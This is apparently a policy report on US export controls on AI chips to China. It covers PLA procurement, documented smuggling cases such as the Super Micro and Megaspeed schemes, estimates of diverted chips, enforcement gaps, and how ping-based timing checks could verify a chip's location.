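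In January 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said in a letter that Nvidia's documents showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in 2024 (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). According to Reuters, Moolenaar acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use at the time and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner. The H800 was legal to sell to China until late 2023. If DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on lawfully bought H800s, as Nvidia maintains, no smuggling was needed for American chips to help build a model the PLA wanted.

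The US government banned DeepSeek from federal agencies in October 2026. Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that the government's stated reasons included the company's servers in China and the risk to sensitive American data, and that DeepSeek called the ban an overstretching of national security. The ban does not show which chips the company used.

### Edge chips in weapons

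A weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio needs its AI on board. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. The module was inside a small Chinese-made computer. Nvidia sells Jetsons for robots, cameras and farm machinery.

A mid-range module from the family, the Orin NX, performs about 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 400. That is a twelfth of the main threshold for data-centre chips, but the module is still about 20 times as fast as the image detector described above would need. Sending one to Russia still generally requires a US licence, under the much broader controls on that country. But Jetsons are cheap, small enough to post in an envelope and sold to hobbyists, so a regulator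 is unlikely to be able to track each one.

Supporters of chip tracking sometimes blur this distinction. The Center for AI Safety's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites American chips recovered from Russian equipment in Ukraine as a reason to pass the bill. But according to CSIS, the bill covers data-centre chips and explicitly excludes edge devices, so it would not have required a location check on the module in the V2U.

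Controlled chips could still improve such a drone indirectly. Its developers might use them to label millions of training images with a large model, or to run thousands of simulated flights. Faster training also lets them update the drone sooner after the enemy changes its camouflage. But a workstation is enough to train a simple detector.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is the most important Chinese supplier of AI chips, and estimates of its output vary widely because they count different things. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors will produce. Feith used estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026. The think tank expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of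 Nvidia's B300 chips, against about 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would equal roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H200s in raw speed.

Huawei may also have a stockpile. It allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS.

Chinese AI chips remain much worse than American ones. Feith says that the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's latest chip at the time, still lagged behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported that a congressional commission again concluded in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips trail Nvidia's and AMD's, and that the PLA was seeking American chips for AI-enabled weapons.

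Chinese developers can nevertheless train large models on domestic hardware. Bresnick mentions one that the start-up Zhipu had recently released. DeepSeek reportedly had trouble when the authorities pushed it to train on Huawei's Ascend chips after its R1 model appeared in January 2025, but by April 2026 it was said to be relying on Huawei and Cambricon, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training one because less can go wrong in the links between chips.

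The PLA's supply of chips may depend less on total Chinese output than on whether the PLA gets priority over other buyers. Even the low estimate of Huawei's output is about 2,500 times the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS counted. If the government gave the PLA priority for a few thousand Ascend chips, it could run language models for many headquarters while China as a whole remained short. Civilian companies would then bear most of the shortage.

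### Open-weight models

An army can also skip the initial training by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights are published. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it by training a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue was 500 tokens long and the researchers went through the set three times, the extra training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H200 could do in ten hours.

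Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against a laboratory in Beijing. The paper is good evidence that adapting a large model takes few resources. It does not show that any unit had put ChatBIT into service, so it is weak evidence about what the PLA uses.

The PLA no longer needs American models for this purpose. Lohn testified in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that Chinese companies have taken the lead among open models, and that Chinese models overall have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. Some models are also partly American and partly Chinese. The DeepSeek-70B that the PLA laboratory wanted was probably the version that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the output of its own R1 model. If so, the laboratory wanted to run an American model, with Chinese improvements, on American chips.

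Chip controls can slow the training of the next open-weight model, but they cannot recall one that is already public. Better small models also reduce the hardware a user needs. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories use AI and collect data with less and less need for the best chips. An army would benefit in the same way when translating documents or scheduling repairs.

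### Does the Chinese military need American chips?

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive whose resignation the company announced in November 2026, argued for years that the PLA did not need American chips and would not trust them. After WireScreen published its findings, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that "China has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Rizzo added that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far above the quantities in the PLA's requests, and that the PLA was also asking for Huawei chips by name.

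China has good reasons to distrust foreign chips. Lohn notes that Beijing may fear relying on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. According to McFaul and Bresnick, many PLA documents require domestic products. A commander would be especially reluctant to put a foreign chip in a missile control system if the chip's maker might be able to disable it. The risk is much smaller for a laboratory that runs simulations on an offline cluster, and much of the documented demand comes from laboratories and technical units.

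The procurement records contradict the strongest version of Huang's claim. PLA units kept seeking Nvidia chips after each round of controls. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, told the Times that the military took about a year to adapt, by relaxing some technical requirements and buying through new kinds of intermediaries. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. Buyers would be unlikely to accept such delays if a Huawei chip suited them equally well. But they may prefer Nvidia only because their programs already run on it, and that preference would fade as engineers rewrote the software.

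Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips describes the largest commercial systems, and most military tasks need far fewer. Sixteen H100s could be very useful to a radar laboratory. But small orders are the easiest to fill with smuggled, rented or Chinese chips, so the controls have the least effect on the purchases that the tender studies document best.

The stronger case for the controls concerns the total number of chips in China. Feith argues that more chips let developers train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Bresnick adds that a lack of advanced hardware may stop the PLA from spreading its AI tools widely, even if individual units can test them, and describes the controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time. If the PLA takes its language models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, anything that slows those companies also slows the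 PLA, even if the PLA never buys an American chip and the shortage falls entirely on civilian firms.

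## How are chips diverted, and on what scale?

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) calls the diversion of AI chips to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. The largest alleged schemes involve tens of thousands of chips. In most of them, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers openly and then sent them on to China with false paperwork.

### From Nvidia to a buyer in China

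Suppose a new cloud company in Malaysia wants 100 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell. The builder sells the finished servers to a distributor, probably one of the few large ones, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics. The distributor sells them to a reseller, which sells them to the Malaysian company. Until BIS changed the rules on November 19, 2026, none of these sales needed a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and nobody in the chain knew of a forbidden use or destination.

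In the usual method, a Malaysian shell company with no data centre has servers repacked and relabelled, ships them to China and closes down, Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Grunewald added that a consignment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A source in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* said the goods often pass through several countries and front companies, with doctored export papers and misleading labels.

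The profits can be very large. The figures for the biggest case in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, work out at about $31,000 per chip. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those rates, the 100 servers would cost about $25 million and sell for $37 million to $50 million.

The first clear violation in this example is the shell company's lie about who will use the servers. The second is the unlicensed reexport to China, which happens after the American companies have been paid.

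| Company | Liability under the EAR | Where the trail can be followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and the server builder | Liable if they knew of the diversion or ignored clear warning signs | Their own sales records and serial numbers |
| Distributor and reseller | The same, including for foreign firms | Private sales records, often in several countries |
| Shell company | Liable for false statements and for the unlicensed reexport | Import papers, until the servers leave its warehouse |
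| Buyer in China | Liable if it knew of the violation, but almost impossible to prosecute | Occasional public documents, such as purchase records |

US officials usually lose track of the servers between the reseller and the shell company's warehouse. American exporters must electronically file the details of each shipment, and BIS can read those filings. But the filings don't show where a server is now, and they don't cover servers shipped from a factory in Taiwan. Companies generally don't have to keep inventory logs either. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full paper trail would not be feasible. They expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low or moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged.

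Diverted chips sometimes resurface in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces in 2024. The New York Times found a similar number that year, and one seller described a single order of 2,000 chips. C4ADS used customs data to identify 50 smaller shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total.

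### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with running a similar but far larger scheme. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

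According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang told executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company which servers to order. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the average price above, that would be roughly 16,000 chips, about eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

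Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, and prosecutors allege that the group filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and used some of them in the company's August 2025 audit. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and a surveillance camera recorded them.

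Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

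On December 8 prosecutors added a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group also diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against the others or establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went there, though the $510 million is the only amount they have tied to particular weeks.

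### Megaspeed and the Blackwell chips in Shanghai

Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

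The other 50,000 may not be in China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully. Epoch AI considers it possible that none were smuggled. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company then imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's refusal to supply a customer may therefore have little effect if server builders or resellers keep selling to that customer.

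More direct evidence appeared in November 2026. Bloomberg found Chinese regulatory filings in which two companies recorded Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*). It traced the number to the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

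BIS reviews license applications for Blackwell shipments to China with a presumption of denial, so a Blackwell rack in Shanghai very probably arrived illegally. The serial number makes it unlikely that Shuoyao made the rack up, but it does not show who moved the rack or whether Megaspeed was involved. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, but the company was not among the three defendants in the December indictment.

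### Other prosecutions

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in one of the first large cases. Singaporean prosecutors do not enforce American export controls, so they accused the men of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The investigation was reportedly linked to suspicions that chips were going to DeepSeek. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes about 5,600 H100s linked to Li Ming, one of the accused, and about 10,000 linked to Aperia, the cloud company where the other two worked. The combined value is $390 million.

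Several American and Taiwanese cases have followed. In the Thai case, prosecutors say Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California supplier on behalf of a company in Thailand (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026; US Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the Florida charges. The nine people indicted in Taiwan reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

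| Case | Quantity | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | About 15,600 H100s | Three men charged with fraud |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2025 | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s | Four people charged |
| Route through Thailand, March 2026 | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips | Three people charged |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | B300 servers | Nine people indicted |
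| California, October 2026 | $300 million worth of servers | One man charged |

Very little of this has been tested at trial. Hao Global's plea deal covers 1,776 chips, about 2 percent of the number Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro scheme.

### What Nvidia has acknowledged

Singapore had already charged the three men, and reporters had found controlled chips on open sale in Shenzhen, when Jensen Huang said in Taiwan in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The New York prosecutors allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China that spring.

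Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated as chief executive, took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, telling its chairman, Tim Scott, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China.

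Huang testified that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted its technology or broken the export controls, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating the company, which had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments.

This distinction matters because of the knowledge standard. A general belief that smuggling happens does not make Nvidia liable for any particular sale, but it weakens any argument that the company had no reason to ask questions when a new customer with no track record places a very large order. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking software (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

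### How many chips have been smuggled?

The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, after the United States banned sales of the H20. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips. The newspaper's figure covers only what it could document in those three months, so it is not an estimate of all smuggling.

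Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the total for 2024 in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. Their inputs, which Epoch AI later reused, were roughly 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. The central estimate was about 140,000 chips, but the range ran from 20,000 to 800,000 because a few very large sellers could greatly change the total. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

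Epoch AI's study, published in April 2026, combined this method with a count of alleged diversions. These totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that adjusts for speed, so a B200 counts as more than two. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The final estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

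| Estimate | Period | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | Over $1 billion, or about 24,000 chips | None given |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The totals from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are closer than they look, because CNAS covered only one year. But ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS study, so the three totals don't independently confirm each other.

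Epoch AI's result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips. If they find 80 percent of all smuggled chips, the true total is 250,000, but if they find only 10 percent, it is 2 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI assumed that investigators most likely find about a quarter, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

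The estimate also relies on two unresolved cases, the Super Micro scheme and Megaspeed's missing chips, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. Epoch AI counted them separately because news reports suggested that Megaspeed used other suppliers. Prosecutors have since alleged that the Super Micro group also worked for Megaspeed, so the list may count some servers twice.

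Trade records provide evidence independent of those cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, since smugglers would need to deceive Malaysian customs but not Chinese customs. However, countries' trade figures also disagree for other reasons, such as differences in how they classify goods, and some of the servers may not have contained controlled chips.

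None of these methods identifies the final user, so they cannot show how many chips went to the PLA. They suggest that smuggling matters for training large models, because even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is about 140 times the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Who enforces the rules?

BIS has few people to investigate violations, and Avellar and Grunewald blame its weak enforcement largely on a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million it received in 2025. The request is still less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro group diverted in about three weeks. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even the full amount would not be enough.

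The shortage is worst abroad, where most diversion happens. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted overseas, and just one covered Southeast Asia. That officer cannot regularly visit every data centre and warehouse in the region, and needs the host government's cooperation to see a local company's records. BIS therefore relies heavily on exporters to check their own customers.

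Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also hidden trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the machines. A tracker can show where a server goes after the shell company's warehouse, when the paperwork is no longer reliable, and can provide evidence for a prosecution. But officials can only plant one if they suspect the shipment before it leaves. Smugglers also know about the trackers, and those who repack every server have a good opportunity to look for them.

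Informants could reveal cases that officials do not already suspect. The replica servers and unmarked boxes in the Super Micro case would have required help from warehouse workers, drivers and office staff, any of whom might have reported the scheme for a large enough reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously on May 20, 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, or at least $10 million for a $100 million fine.

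The bill would also require BIS to set up a secure reporting portal and to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to NTD. It would bar employers from punishing workers for reporting a suspected violation. The fines would pay for the programme, but the 60-day deadline could add to BIS's workload before any money came in. Informants outside the United States might also doubt that American law could protect them from a local employer.

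A House committee approved a companion bill in April 2026, but it is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists those three as the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

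## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A server can calculate a chip's maximum distance by timing the chip's reply to a message, because no signal travels faster than light. This method, called ping-based location verification, needs no inspector or satellite receiver. It can show that a chip is not in China, but it usually cannot distinguish between nearby cities. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, already contains some of the parts the method needs.

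### Why not use satellites?

A phone uses signals from GPS satellites to find its position, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. An AI chip could in principle do the same and report its location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the options in 2024. Its report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, advises against relying on GPS alone, mainly because the signals are easy to fake. Equipment costing about $200 can broadcast false signals that a receiver will accept as real.

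The walls of a data centre often block the real signals as well, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). An owner could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable down to the servers, but the reading would then give the antenna's position, and the antenna could stay in Malaysia after the chips had left.

Other common methods have similar problems. A device can work out where it is from nearby Wi-Fi routers and mobile masts, but AI chips have no antenna for these either, and the networks were not built to stop a chip's owner from faking its location. An internet address gives a rough location, but anyone can disguise it by sending traffic through a computer in another country.

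All of these methods depend on information that passes through the owner's equipment before anyone checks it. With timing, a government or manufacturer measures the reply time on its own server. The owner can still interfere with the reply, but mostly by slowing it down, which makes the chip look farther away.

Satellite signals may still be useful as a second check. Europe's Galileo system adds a cryptographic signature to some of its signals, which makes them harder to forge. An unsigned technical proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS study and suggests using such signals at data centres near the border of a restricted country, where timing may not be precise enough.

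### One check, step by step

Ping-based checks rely on attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or state. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key and a certificate containing a matching public key. The chip uses the secret key to digitally sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but forging it requires the secret key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is on the silicon die, where it is very difficult to remove.

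Suppose a cloud company tells BIS that it keeps a particular chip in Singapore. To check this, BIS or Nvidia could use a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. A simple version of the check would go as follows:

1. The company's machine opens an encrypted connection to the landmark, which checks the chip's certificate.
2. The landmark generates a long random number, called a challenge, and records the time as it sends the number to the chip.
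3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns it.
4. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the operator combines their results.

The landmark has to generate a new random number for each challenge. If it always sent the same message, a smuggler could record the chip's signed reply, ship the chip to Shenzhen, and leave a laptop in Singapore to answer with the recording.

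AI chips do not usually manage their own internet connections, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages. The technical proposal requires that this processor be unable to copy the chip's key or sign anything itself. Otherwise the processor could stay in Singapore and answer without the chip, and the landmark would measure the processor's response time instead of the chip's.

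The landmark keeps the shortest of the 20 reply times because congestion can only add delay. If 19 replies take between 4 and 9 milliseconds and one takes 3, the chip must be close enough to reply in 3. Averaging them would make the chip seem farther away than it could be.

The owner also has to cooperate. Company firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the data centre's staff must let the landmarks' messages through. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, which may be a reason to investigate but does not show where the chip is.

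### From milliseconds to kilometres

During the round trip, the signal travels to the chip and back. The chip can therefore be no farther away than half the distance that a signal could cover in that time:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If the Singapore landmark gets a valid reply in 3 ms, the chip is within about 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 ms to answer over fibre, so the chip that replied in 3 ms cannot be there.

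Radio signals and lasers travel through air or space faster than light travels through fibre, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a reply that takes 3 ms could come from up to 450 km away, and a reply from Shenzhen would need at least 17 ms. The resulting circle is wider, but no signal can travel faster than the vacuum limit, so an official who has to prove that a chip is outside China would do better to use it.

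| Reply time at a Singapore landmark | Farthest distance over fibre | Farthest distance at vacuum speed | Cities that come within the vacuum limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Johor Bahru, Batam |
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Kuala Lumpur |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Jakarta, Bangkok |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Shenzhen, Manila |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Shanghai |

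If a reply takes between 17 and 26 ms, the limit based on the speed of light in fibre rules out Shenzhen, but the limit based on its speed in a vacuum does not. To reply that quickly from Shenzhen, the smuggler would need an unusually fast and direct link for most of the way.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip spends signing, which the landmark cannot distinguish from travel time. If signing took 20 ms, even a landmark in the same building could establish only that the chip was within 2,000 km. The operator could subtract a standard signing time, but this is safe only if no chip can sign faster than that.

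Cryptographers have a better solution, called distance bounding. The chip commits in advance to a set of secret bits. When the challenge arrives, the chip almost instantly combines it with those bits and sends back the result. It signs a record of the whole exchange afterwards, so the landmark has to time only the fast part. The AI chip itself must give the fast answer, which may require changing how it communicates with the rest of the server.

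### Why a delay cannot give an address

The 3 ms reply rules out Shenzhen but does not confirm that the chip is in Singapore. The calculation gives only a maximum distance, and the 300 km circle also includes Johor Bahru in Malaysia, Batam in Indonesia and part of Sumatra. A chip in any of these places could have produced the same reply. If the company's licence covered only Singapore, the check would not show whether the company had broken it.

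Slow replies are even less informative, because cables do not run in straight lines and every router on the way adds a little delay. Some internet providers also send traffic between two local addresses through another country. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection might take 40 ms to answer, which is long enough for a signal to reach Shenzhen and return, and a chip in Shenzhen might take just as long. Timing can therefore rule out China when the reply is fast, but it cannot confirm that a chip is there.

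According to IAPS, finding a chip that could be anywhere is much harder than confirming that it is outside restricted countries. To find it, the operator needs good landmarks all over the world and has to work out where the slow replies come from. Confirming that a chip in Malaysia is not in China requires only one sufficiently fast reply. IAPS thinks this narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It estimates that timing methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the network.

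### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's reply time limits the chip's location to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 ms, so the fibre limit puts the chip within 500 km of Singapore, which excludes all of Thailand. A second landmark, in Bangkok, gets a reply in 13 ms, which puts the chip within 1,300 km of Bangkok. This excludes Singapore and Johor Bahru, which are about 1,400 km from Bangkok.

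The remaining area contains Kuala Lumpur, much of the Malay Peninsula and part of the Sumatran coast. This supports the company's statement but doesn't confirm it. If the signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the circles are 50% wider and the area also includes Singapore and southern Thailand, but China is still far outside it.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this principle on a real cloud machine. The researchers timed messages between the machine and internet measurement points with published coordinates, and drew a circle around each point. They compared the circles with the machine's true location and with 11 decoy data-centre sites around the world. The measurements were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine decoys, but two decoys remained possible, so the circles alone could not identify the right data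 centre.

The test also showed why landmarks need verified locations. Of the 169 measurement points that responded, one reported a reply in under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for any signal to cover the distance in that time. The registered location was therefore wrong. The researchers discarded the result by looking for the location consistent with as many of the points as possible. A landmark network for export controls could use a similar method to limit the damage from a faulty or compromised server.

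The spacing of landmarks matters most near borders. The coast of mainland China is roughly 170 km from Taipei. To rule out the mainland, a landmark in Taipei would need a reply within about 1.7 ms, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or about 1.1 ms, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. The technical proposal therefore recommends particularly dense coverage around Taiwan. It also recommends giving preference to data centres with direct connections to local internet providers, because an indirect route can make a nearby chip look distant.

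*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to the chip can give a much more precise location. A reply in 0.05 ms over fibre would put the chip within 5 km of the landmark. It would still be difficult to tell Johor Bahru from Singapore where the strait between them is only about a kilometre wide. A kilometre of fibre adds 0.01 ms to the round trip, and ordinary variation in network traffic often changes the delay by more than that.

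### Using past measurements

The physical limits overstate the distance because they assume a straight cable and no delay at the routers. An operator can draw smaller circles by measuring how real networks behave. In the technical proposal's recommended scheme, the landmarks regularly time messages to one another. Because the operator knows where the landmarks are, it can work out how far apart two machines usually are for a given delay. It then chooses a limit that covers about 95 percent of the measurements.

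For example, the operator might find that when a reply takes 3 ms, the two landmarks are less than 180 km apart in 95 percent of cases. It could then draw a 180 km circle around Singapore instead of a 300 km one. But about one in twenty of the known pairs would be farther apart than that, so the smaller circle is a statistical estimate, and it could make an honest company look suspicious if the company's connection were unusually direct.

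The proposal therefore recommends comparing a chip's measurements over hours or days and flagging the chip only if they are consistently suspicious. Investigators could then trace the messages' route, or ask the internet provider about it, before accusing anyone.

A chip's past response times can also help show whether it has moved. If it has responded to the Singapore landmark in 2 ms for a year and then starts taking 30 ms, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider. IAPS suggests treating such a change as a reason to look more closely. A registry of each chip's owner and expected location would make the comparison much more useful, because an investigator would know whom to ask.

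### How much does a check reveal to others?

A ping-based check does not need access to the customer's data. The chip signs a random number, and the landmark records which chip answered and how long the reply took. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the method "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". This protects the owner's privacy, but the reply also does not show what the chip is used for.

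Some owners may not want to disclose even an approximate location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a reversed version in which the chip contacts the landmarks, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own location from their replies. It then signs a limited statement, for example that it is in a permitted area. BIS would learn whether the chip complied without learning which city it was in. This version requires much more trust in the chip's hardware and software, because the chip both makes the measurement and signs the result.

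### The H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of the ping-based check for Nvidia's H100. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, also cites working H100 prototypes. These prototypes are possible because the H100 already supports attestation. Intel offers a service that checks signed evidence from Nvidia's chips, so a customer renting one for sensitive work can confirm that it is genuine and correctly configured.

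The prototypes are good evidence that the method does not require a new generation of chips, but weaker evidence of how it would perform across thousands of data centres with different internet providers and owners who may not want to cooperate.

Before the method could be used widely, Nvidia or AMD would have to change their chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, so that the chips could communicate securely with the landmarks. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that this probably would not be much work for Nvidia.

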